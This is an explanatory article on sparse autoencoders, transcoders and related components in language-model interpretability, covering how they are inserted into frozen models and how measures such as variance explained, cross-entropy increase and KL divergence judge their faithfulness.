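# Faithfulness of sparse interpretable components added to pretrained language models

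## Sparse components and how they are inserted into a frozen model

A sparse component is a small neural network that researchers attach to a pretrained language model to make the model's internal activity readable. It has many internal units, called latents, but only a few are nonzero on any one word of text. Researchers hope that each latent will therefore have a meaning a person can put into words, such as "legal terms" or "a closing bracket is due". They usually keep the language model's own weights fixed, or frozen, while the component trains. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's weights and activity to find out how it produces its outputs.

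The most common sparse component is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to copy the model's internal activity using few latents at a time. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about the original activity from the copy. To follow that disagreement, readers need to know what the component copies and where the copy is inserted into the model.

### Inside the language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. In Pythia-70M, a small open model common in this research, $d$ is 512. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Let $x_t^l$ be the vector at token $t$ on entry to layer $l$. In a lightly simplified form of the notation that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature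 Circuits*, use, the layer computes

$$m_t^l = x_t^l + \sum_h \mathrm{attn}^{l,h}(x_t^l;\, x_{1:t}^l), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = m_t^l + \mathrm{MLP}^l(m_t^l).$$

The attention heads, indexed by $h$, bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. (The Pythia models run attention and MLP side by side on the same input, which changes the second equation slightly.)

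Both parts add their result to the existing vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this stream, and after the last layer the model converts the stream into next-token probabilities. Below, "activation" means any of these intermediate vectors.

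### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons, the individual numbers in the middle of an MLP, rarely have one clear meaning in language models, although they are the obvious units to study. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. This is called polysemanticity. There is even less reason to expect the coordinates of the residual stream to have a meaning, because applying an invertible linear map to the representation and undoing it in the weights that follow would change the coordinates without changing the model's behavior.

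*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered the explanation that most later work assumes. In this account, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes some interference, because one active feature looks like a faint activation of others. The paper demonstrated superposition in a tiny network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all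 five as a pentagon.

Sparsity keeps such a packed code readable. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a system that stores colours in two dimensions. The system assigns red the vector $(1, 0)$, green $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, and represents a colour by adding these in proportion. Dark red, which is one third red and nothing else, becomes $(\tfrac13, 0)$. Salmon, with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, has the same vector because the green and blue cancel part of the red, so the two colours cannot be told apart from the vector alone. If every colour may use at most two of the three primaries, salmon is excluded and each vector represents exactly one colour.

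They then ask when a simple formula can recover which features are active. Put the $n$ feature directions into the columns of a matrix $W$, so that a pattern of features $x$ gives the activation $h = Wx$. The estimate is

$$\hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The product $W^\top h$ returns each feature's own value plus a little leakage from the others, and a slightly negative $b$ pushes the leakage below zero, where ReLU removes it. For well-spread directions and features that switch on at random, recovery succeeds with high probability while the expected number of active features is up to about the order of $d/\log n$. If it has to succeed for every possible pattern, the limit falls to around $\sqrt d$.

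All this is theory about idealised networks. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of it applies to real ones, and some features in language models seem to have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Still, it gives researchers something to look for, namely a large set of directions such that each activation is a sum of a few of them.

### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows $W$ for a real model, so an SAE has to learn it from examples. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the SAE maps an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers to $n$ latents $z$ and back again:

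$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder and has the same form as the recovery formula above. Latent $i$ reads from the direction in row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and writes to the direction in column $i$ of the decoder, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The output $\hat x$ is a weighted sum of the active latents' writing directions. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses by having fewer units than its input, an SAE usually has far more. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used 64 times as many latents as dimensions. The SAE can't trivially copy its input because only a few latents may be active at once.

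The standard training loss has one term for each aim:

$$\mathcal L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sum of the latent values, which pushes them towards zero with a strength set by $\lambda$. The aim is to keep L0, the average number of latents active per token, small, but a count has no useful gradient, so training penalizes the sum instead. This penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active. In addition, halving every latent and doubling every writing direction would lower the penalty without changing the copy. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevented this by fixing the length of the directions.

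Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero, so L0 is $k$ by construction and the loss is squared error alone. JumpReLU, another common variant, gives each latent a learned threshold and sets the latent to zero when its value is below the threshold.

To train an SAE, one runs the frozen model over a large amount of text, records the activations at a chosen point in the model, and fits the SAE to them. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Large SAEs tend to waste capacity on dead latents, which stop activating during training and never recover. Up to 90% of latents died in some of their runs without countermeasures. With better initialization and an extra loss term for dead latents, 7% died in the largest SAE.

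The latents get their meanings only after training, when a person or, more usually these days, another language model looks at the text that activates each one. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent in a Pythia model that fires almost only on apostrophes. Subtracting it from the residual stream weakened the prediction of the token "s" more than any other, as expected if the latent helps the model complete "let's". Other latents fired on apostrophes in other contexts, such as before "ll".

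The loss above does not include the model's predictions. An SAE trained only on squared activation error and sparsity is called a reconstruction-only SAE.

### Inserting the component

Replacing the original with the copy tests whether the copy is an adequate substitute. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens* (2026) describes the procedure for an SAE on the residual stream.

1. Run the frozen model on a text as far as layer $l$, and take the activation $h$ at each token.
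2. Encode $h$ to get a value for every latent.
3. Keep the active latents and set the rest to zero, giving the sparse code $z$.
4. Decode $z$ into an approximate activation $\hat h$.
5. Put $\hat h$ where $h$ was.
6. Run the remaining layers with their original weights and read off the next-token probabilities.

The result is a replacement model, in which the output of sparse components replaces one or more of the original network's activations or whole layers. Researchers compare its predictions with the original network's, using the measures described in the next section.

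Small choices in the procedure matter. For example, *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens* applies a TopK rule at step 3 to every SAE it tests, including SAEs trained with a different rule, so the code it tests may differ from the one the SAE would normally produce. Errors can also build up when components are inserted at several layers, because the component at layer 5 receives activations already altered at layer 4, which are unlike any it was trained on.

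### What each way of attaching a component lets one claim

**Outright replacement** is the procedure just described. It is a demanding test when the SAE is on the residual stream, because every later layer then receives information about the text only through the sparse code. If the replacement model gives nearly the same predictions as the original, which is called output faithfulness, the active latents and their writing directions hold nearly everything those later layers needed. If the predictions get worse, something is missing from the sparse code, but the test does not identify what.

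In practice something usually is missing. Marks and colleagues wrote each activation in Pythia-70M as

$$h = \hat h + e,$$

where the error term $e$ is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. It accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance, which sounds tolerable. Yet when they removed the error terms from the residual stream, the circuits they were studying (small subnetworks of latents behind one behaviour, here choosing between singular and plural verbs) lost much of their performance. Removing the errors from the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. That makes sense, since those outputs are only additions to a stream that otherwise continues intact.

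Outright replacement is also poorly suited to experiments on single latents. If one switches off the apostrophe latent and inserts the decoded result, both the edit and the lost error term change the predictions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes this point and gives the usual remedy.

**Replacement with the error term** means adding $e$ back after decoding. Since $\hat h + e$ is just $h$, the model's output stays exactly as it was. Now change the code from $z$ to $z'$ and keep $e$ as it is. The later layers receive

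$$h' = \hat h' + e = h + W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z' - z),$$

where $\hat h'$ is the activation decoded from $z'$. An edit of size zero has no effect, and whatever does change in the output comes from the edit. Cunningham and colleagues used this form on sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", swapping in the latent values from a version with Vanessa in Bob's place and leaving all else in the activation alone. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) splices SAEs into Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, in the same spirit: it computes the errors once on the unaltered input and holds them fixed.

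Such an experiment can show that a specific change to a specific latent has a specific effect on the output. This is causal evidence about the intervention, but it does not show how the model computes without it. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the edited activation may be one the model does not normally produce.

The unchanged output, however, is no evidence that the component reconstructs the activation well. If an SAE's decoder returned zero for every input, $\hat h$ would be 0, the error term would equal all of $h$, and the model with both in place would still predict exactly as before. The error term carries whatever the SAE misses. It has as many dimensions as the activation, no sparsity constraint, and no latents to label what it contains. Any real SAE lies somewhere between this extreme and a perfect copy, and one cannot tell where from the output alone.

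A careful analysis therefore accounts for the error terms. Marks and colleagues include them as nodes in their circuits, alongside the latents, and measure how much of a behaviour depends on them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do the same for Anthropic's models and report a case where the method failed. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware, but almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

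**Reading alongside** is the least intrusive option. The encoder computes which latents are active, and the original activation passes on unchanged. This suits monitoring, where a latent that fires on some kind of text may serve as an alarm. It shows only that the activation contains enough information for the encoder to detect that kind of text, not whether any later layer uses that information. The activation may also carry information that no latent captures.

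### Components that predict a layer's output

An SAE describes an activation at one point and does not replace the computation between two points. A **transcoder** predicts an MLP's output from its input. It has the same equations as an SAE but a different target, and Dunefsky and colleagues train it on $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2$ plus the usual sparsity penalty, where $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output. Once the transcoder replaces the MLP, the direct influence of an earlier latent on a later one at the same token is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its writing direction with the later latent's reading direction. This dot product is the same for all texts, whereas SAEs on either side of an ordinary MLP do not provide such a fixed multiplier.

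A **skip transcoder** adds a plain linear path from input to output. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, define it as

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

With only a few latents active, a transcoder can express only a restricted linear map, and the extra path makes up for that. The path is also a second kind of bypass, because the term $W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x$ acts on every token regardless of which latents are active, so part of the prediction comes from a dense matrix without labels. Unlike an error term, it is a fixed linear function that one could study, but Paulo and colleagues left a deeper analysis to future work.

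A **cross-layer transcoder (CLT)** is a set of transcoders, one per layer, trained together. Each latent reads from the residual stream at its own layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones, so the prediction for layer $\ell$ sums contributions from every layer up to $\ell$. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a CLT and left attention unchanged. With the largest CLT, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. Adding the error terms back for a given prompt makes the match exact, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that the two models may still reach the answer by different mechanisms. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model how a CLT can turn a many-step computation into a shallow one with the same output.

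### Latents tied to named concepts

In all of these, the latents get their names after training, but a supervised variant fixes the names beforehand. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on questions about invented people, froze it, and trained an SAE on one layer. They reserved one latent for each of six relations (e.g. BIRTH_CITY) and left 10,000 others free. After ordinary SAE training, they added losses that make the right reserved latent respond to each question, keep its information out of the free latents, and let a small extra network predict the answer from the reserved latents alone. Suppressing the latent for the relation in the question and activating another should then make the model answer about the other relation. This worked 94.8% of the time on questions involving a single relation. Yang and colleagues note that the neat mapping from relation to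 latent is a product of the training objective and need not reflect how GPT-2 arranges the information.

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, use only task labels, such as whether a comment is toxic, and name the concept units afterwards. Their adapters read the hidden states at several layers without changing them. They train a prediction head on the adapters' summaries, so the final classification depends on the adapters. Inspecting them therefore reveals more about the new classifier than about how the pretrained model predicts text. Other designs in this family let some information bypass the concepts to maintain accuracy. In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe these side channels as trading some structural fidelity for capability. One system they cover uses adversarial training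 to remove concept information from the side channel, which suggests that such information tends to end up there if nothing prevents it.

### Copying an activation and preserving its use

Squared error weights all directions of an activation equally, but later layers depend on some directions more than others. For example, an activation might have a part of size 10 that no later layer uses and a part of size 1 that determines whether the model writes "is" or "are". An SAE that reproduces the large part exactly and drops the small one has a squared error of 1, about 1% of the activation's squared norm. An SAE that keeps the small part and gets the large one wrong by a tenth has the same squared error, but only the first SAE changes the model's output, by breaking its grammar.

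In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reproduce every activation exactly by having a latent for each point in activation space. It would be as sparse as possible but would explain nothing. The original model's predictions would be preserved, but the latents would have no relation to the steps by which the model reached them. Researchers call a component mechanistically faithful when it arrives at its output by the same intermediate steps as the original model. Experiments therefore have to test whether a component trained to copy activations also preserves what the model does with them.

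## Measures of faithfulness, and why they can disagree

Researchers judge a sparse component partly by comparing the model's original activations with the ones that replace them, and partly by comparing the predictions the model makes in each case. The two comparisons often agree, but they can rank components in opposite orders. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which documents a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, notes that the field has no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality reliably.

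### Error in the activation

Let $h$ be the activation that the frozen model computes at some token, $\hat h$ the component's approximation, and $e = h - \hat h$ the error term. The squared error is $\lVert e \rVert_2^2$, averaged over many tokens. The raw number means little, because activations are much larger in some models and layers than in others. Researchers therefore divide it by the error they would get from using the average activation $\bar h$ for every token:

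$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2}.$$

This is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and $1 - \mathrm{FVU}$ is the fraction of variance explained. A component that always outputs the average explains 0% of the variance, and a perfect copy explains 100%. The formula is the same for a transcoder, with the MLP's output as the target.

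### Error in the predictions

Nothing in FVU depends on the layers that come after $h$. To include them, one inserts $\hat h$, runs the rest of the model and looks at the next-token probabilities. A model's cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. The cross-entropy increase is

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{CE}(\hat h) - \mathrm{CE}(h),$$

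where the argument shows which activation the later layers receive. *Gemma Scope* uses this as its primary measure and FVU as a secondary one.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) report in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, has a cross-entropy of 3.139 nats (natural-log units) on their test text. Inserting a reconstruction-only SAE with an L0 of 69.4 into the residual stream at layer 6 raises this by 0.145 to 3.284. Exponentiating these values gives the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty, which is about 23 for the original model and 27 for the model with the SAE.

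Many papers put such an increase on a scale from 0 to 100% by comparing it with the damage from deleting the activation altogether. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines this fraction of loss recovered as

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\hat h) - \mathrm{CE}(h)}{\mathrm{CE}(0) - \mathrm{CE}(h)},$$

where $\mathrm{CE}(0)$ is the loss with the activation set to zero.

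This measure makes SAEs on the residual stream look more faithful than they are, because zeroing the stream removes everything that earlier layers computed and makes the loss enormous. Suppose the loss rises to 10 in GPT-2 small, a little below the 10.8 of a uniform guess over the model's 50,257 tokens. The SAE above then recovers $1 - 0.145/6.861$, or about 98%, and an SAE that raised the loss by 1 nat would still recover 85%. Gao and colleagues report that their SAE with 16 million latents recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this formula, yet with the SAE in place GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. They prefer the compute figure, although it requires knowing how loss falls with compute in that model family.

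A milder baseline makes the percentage more informative. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the activation with the batch average instead of zero. The average already contains what most tokens share, so the percentage measures only what the SAE adds about the particular token. Using the average also gives later layers an input closer to what they normally receive.

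Even so, percentages from different places in a model are hard to compare, as *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out about its own scores. Suppose deleting the output of one attention layer raises the loss by only 0.2 nats. An SAE there that recovers 80% raises the loss by 0.04 nats, less than a third of the increase from the residual-stream SAE that recovers 98%. For most purposes, the raw increase in nats is safer to report.

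Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that came next. KL divergence takes in the whole distribution. If the original model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the replacement model gives it $q_i$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the original model gives "cat" 0.4, "dog" 0.5 and "fox" 0.1, and the replacement model swaps the values for "dog" and "fox". If the text goes on with "cat", the cross-entropy increase is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.64 nats.

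If $r_i$ is the true frequency of token $i$ in this context, the expected cross-entropy increase is $\sum_i r_i \log(p_i/q_i)$. This equals the KL divergence when $r = p$, meaning the original model's probabilities are exactly right. When they are wrong, the replacement model may predict better than the original, which makes the increase negative.

Gains and losses of this kind cancel in an average. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of words the model would otherwise copy from earlier in the text. A cut-down version of the head that kept only this behaviour reproduced 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but 45% when the researchers counted the size of each change and ignored its sign. KL divergence is never negative, so it has no such cancellation. This makes it the better measure of whether two models behave alike, while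 cross-entropy shows whether the change made the model worse.

A more tangible test is to let both models write. From each of $N$ prompts, each model produces a continuation by always choosing its most likely token. The share of generated text left unchanged is

$$\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1[\hat y_i = y_i],$$

where $y_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are the two continuations of prompt $i$ and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. The result depends heavily on length. If the models agree on 99% of single tokens given the same preceding text, continuations of 100 tokens will be identical only about 37% of the time. It also ignores confidence. The top token's probability can drop from 98% to 60% without changing a word, while a negligible shift can flip a near tie and send the rest of the text elsewhere.

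All these figures are averages over a sample of text, so they do not limit how far the models may differ on other text. Formal bounds try to set such a limit.

### Why sparsity has to be equal

Every measure above improves when more latents are allowed to be active. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. An SAE with an L0 of 100 and a cross-entropy increase of 0.10 is therefore not clearly better than one with an L0 of 50 and an increase of 0.15. A fair comparison holds L0 fixed, and preferably the total number of latents too, because having more latents to choose from also makes a low error easier to reach.

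Because it is hard to match L0 exactly across two training methods, researchers train a series of SAEs with each method, from very sparse to less sparse, and plot cross-entropy increase against L0. An SAE lies on the Pareto curve if no other SAE in the series has both a lower L0 and a smaller increase. If one method's curve is below the other's at every L0, the vertical gap is how much less it damages the predictions at a given L0, and the horizontal gap is how many fewer active latents it needs for a given level of damage. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how sparse a description one wants.

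The range of L0 over which methods are compared also matters. Braun and colleagues compare theirs between an L0 of 50 and 300. In GPT-2 small, the loss starts to climb steeply below about 50, and 300 is already large relative to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream.

How much a higher L0 appears to help can depend on the measure of faithfulness. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models at target L0 values of 80 and 160. Doubling L0 had little effect on the variance explained but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions, so variance explained alone would have made the extra active latents look nearly useless.

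### An example with two coordinates

We can work out such a split for the earlier example, where a large part of the activation goes unused and a small part decides between "is" and "are". Let $h = (10, 1)$, where the first coordinate is the unused part. The logits are the scores that the model turns into probabilities, and the logit of "is" exceeds that of "are" by 4 times the second coordinate. The original model therefore gives "is" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98.2%. The SAE has one latent for each coordinate, and only one latent may be active.

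| | Keep $(10, 0)$ | Keep $(0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 100 |
| Share of squared length lost | 1% | 99% |
| Probability of "is" | 50% | 98.2% |
| KL divergence | 0.60 nats | 0 |

The KL divergence in the first column is $0.982\log(0.982/0.5) + 0.018\log(0.018/0.5)$. Training on squared error selects this column, in which the model can no longer tell singular from plural. Training on the output selects the other, in which the SAE discards nearly all of the activation and the predictions stay exactly as they were. (A single latent that wrote along $(10, 1)$ could copy this activation perfectly, but it would fail on others in which the two coordinates vary independently.)

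The general rule takes only a few lines to derive. Let $\delta$ be the change in the logits when $\hat h$ replaces $h$. Substituting the new probabilities into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \log \sum_i p_i e^{\delta_i} - \sum_i p_i \delta_i.$$

When $\delta$ is small, the first-order terms cancel. What remains is half the variance of $\delta$ under the original probabilities, $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F \delta$, with $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. A small error also changes the logits almost linearly, so $\delta \approx -Je$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. Together these give

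$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) \approx \tfrac12\, e^\top J^\top F J\, e, \qquad\text{whereas}\qquad \lVert e\rVert_2^2 = e^\top I\, e.$$

Squared error uses the identity matrix $I$, which gives every direction the same weight. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this loss as assigning an SAE's capacity according to distance in activation space. In the KL formula, the weight of a direction depends on the model. The formula gives an error zero weight if later layers do not respond to it, so that $Je = 0$, or if it raises all the logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Both $J$ and $F$ change from text to text, so a fixed rescaling of the coordinates cannot make squared error match the KL formula. In a real model, attention also carries an error at one token forward to the predictions at later ones, and a full calculation would include those effects.

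The formula holds only for small errors, and the error in the example is large. There $J^\top F J$ has a single nonzero entry, $16 \times 0.982 \times 0.018 \approx 0.28$, so the formula puts the damage from losing the second coordinate at half of that, about 0.14 nats. The exact value is 0.60. The original model's probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that a slight change in its logits barely moves them. As the logit difference shrinks, the probabilities become less extreme and each further change has more effect. If the error in the second coordinate were 0.1 instead of 1, the formula would give 0.0014, close to the exact value of 0.0016. Gradient-based estimates of an SAE's damage can be too low for the same reason when the errors are large.

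### How far apart the measures are in real models

Squared error is a fairly good guide to how much SAEs trained in the same way damage a model's predictions, though it would be a poor training objective if most activations looked like $(10, 1)$. Gao and colleagues fixed L0, varied only the size of the SAE, and found a clean power law linking squared error to both KL divergence and cross-entropy increase. But the relation depended on the encoder, and at the same squared error, TopK SAEs damaged GPT-2 small's predictions less than the alternatives did. The relation also no longer held when they changed the number of active latents after training. One can therefore use squared error with some confidence to choose between two sizes of the same SAE, but with much less confidence to choose between two methods.

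Variance explained can also fail badly for particular models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined middle layers of ten models in which a few coordinates take huge values at certain tokens. Because of these massive activations, a single direction holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Let $w_1$ be its share. The total FVU then splits into

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_1 + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}},$$

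where $\mathrm{FVU}_1$ is the unexplained fraction along the dominant direction and $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ the unexplained fraction of everything else. SAEs copy the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported FVU. In Qwen-2.5-7B that factor is roughly 890. The SAEs there explain 99.96% of the variance and still miss 33% of the variance outside the one direction.

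Unlike the first coordinate in the example, the dominant direction is useful to the model. Massive activations draw attention to particular tokens, and models can perform much worse without them. But they affect the score so much that everything else barely counts. When Delisle and Tan passed the dominant direction around the SAE unchanged and trained the SAE on the remainder, the damage to the model's predictions fell by up to 44% at the same sparsity. The improvement was largest where that direction was most dominant.

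### What the error terms contain

If some directions matter much more than others, the effect of an SAE's errors depends on their direction. In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested this on SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. For each activation, Gurnee measured the length of the SAE's error, then moved the original activation by the same length in a random direction. The SAE's reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities about two to four and a half times as much as the random change did. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed to point in just the directions the model was most sensitive to.

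Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, traced most of the gap to the choice of random direction. By the formula above, a small error of length $\lVert e\rVert$ in a uniformly random direction has an expected KL divergence of

$$\frac{\lVert e\rVert_2^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{tr}(J^\top F J),$$

which averages the model's sensitivity over all $d$ directions. Real activations do not spread evenly over all directions, and the model may hardly respond to those in which they seldom vary. A fair comparison needs random errors that resemble differences between real activations. An earlier attempt had moved the activation towards another, randomly generated one. That partly subtracts the original activation, which is damaging in itself. Lee and Heimersheim instead took two other activations, neither of them the one under test, and moved along the difference between them.

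Against this baseline, the effect of the SAE errors no longer looked unusual. At layer 6, they had nearly the same effect as the random differences, across SAEs with different L0, though the match was less close at other layers. This largely resolves the puzzle, but it is hardly a success for SAEs, because if an SAE kept what the model needs and dropped the rest, its errors should be much less harmful than an ordinary difference of the same length.

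Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map from the activation $h$ to the error $e$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE, whereas it would have predicted none if the errors were random noise. A linear readout of $h$ predicted 70 to 95% of the variance of the error's squared length. Engels and colleagues take this to mean that the SAE mostly fails to learn some large subspaces.

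By contrast, the rest of the error, which no linear map of $h$ predicts, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the SAEs grew at fixed L0. If that trend continues, adding latents alone will not remove this error. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on only the unpredictable part, the reconstructions were less accurate and the latents harder to interpret than when they trained on the predictable part. Both parts of the error raised the cross-entropy roughly in proportion to their size.

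### Sufficiency and necessity for a task

An average over ordinary text can hide the loss of an ability that only a few sentences require. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) therefore test SAEs on one task that earlier work had traced through GPT-2 small. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". They score the model by the logit difference between the two names, which averages about 3.3 in the unaltered model. They intervene on whole groups of attention heads that share a role, such as detecting the repeated name.

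Write $D(\cdot)$ for the average logit difference when the later computation receives the activation in brackets. The first score is

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{D(\hat h)}{D(h)}.$$

A value near 1 means that the reconstruction alone contains enough for the model to prefer the right name as strongly as before. To test necessity, Makelov and colleagues remove the reconstruction and leave only the average activation and the error term:

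$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\lvert D(\bar h + e) - D(\bar h)\rvert}{\lvert D(h) - D(\bar h)\rvert}.$$

Suppose the average activation alone gives a logit difference of 0.3. If adding the error term raises the logit difference to 0.6, the error contains little of the information needed for the task, and necessity is $1 - 0.3/3.0 = 0.9$. If adding the error term raises it to 2.7, the model keeps most of its ability without the reconstruction, and necessity is only 0.2.

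The two scores can disagree. Later layers might be able to recover the name from either the reconstruction or the error alone. Sufficiency would then be high and necessity low, and an analysis of the latents would miss the information about the name in the error.

Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs that did well on both tests when trained on sentences from this task, but not when trained on general web text, probably because such text is a poor match for the task. This is a limitation because researchers mostly want general SAEs that they can apply to behaviours nobody has yet traced.

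Sufficiency and necessity measure the reconstruction as a whole, so a high score does not show that any single latent has a clear role. To test whether latents have clear roles, Makelov and colleagues change a few latents in an activation to replace one name with another. They then measure edit accuracy, which is how often the model predicts the same next token as it would with the activation from a sentence that contained the other name.

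Studies of circuits use a similar ratio. Let $m(C)$ be the task score when everything outside the circuit $C$ takes its average value, $m(M)$ the score of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the score when every part takes its average value. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

On prompts where the full model barely prefers the right answer, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value. Faithfulness also depends on the circuit's size. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that circuits of roughly 100 latents in Pythia-70M explained most of the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, but that the smaller circuits researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21.

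### Same output, same steps, readable latents

Cross-entropy increase, KL divergence and the share of unchanged text all measure output faithfulness, as does sufficiency on the narrower scale of one task. None of them tests mechanistic faithfulness. A partial check is to compare the activations after the insertion point with the original ones. If the component sits at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat a^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ in the original and the replacement model, the squared error at later layers is

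$$\frac{1}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2.$$

Braun and colleagues use this measure because an SAE trained on the model's output might rely on a transformation in a later layer that the original model uses for another purpose or not at all. Their output-trained SAEs did produce much larger errors at later layers than SAEs trained only on reconstruction, with about the same increase in cross-entropy.

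A low error at later layers is good evidence that the computation after the insertion point proceeds as usual. A high error is harder to interpret, because the measure is a squared error, which counts differences even if they don't affect the output. In the two-coordinate example, the SAE that keeps $(0, 1)$ removes a large coordinate that later layers don't use. The residual stream carries this gap of 10 through all later layers, adding 100 to the squared error at each one, although the model's choice between "is" and "are" is unchanged. The measure also leaves out what happens inside the inserted component, which one can check directly only in a model whose mechanism is already known, such as a toy model.

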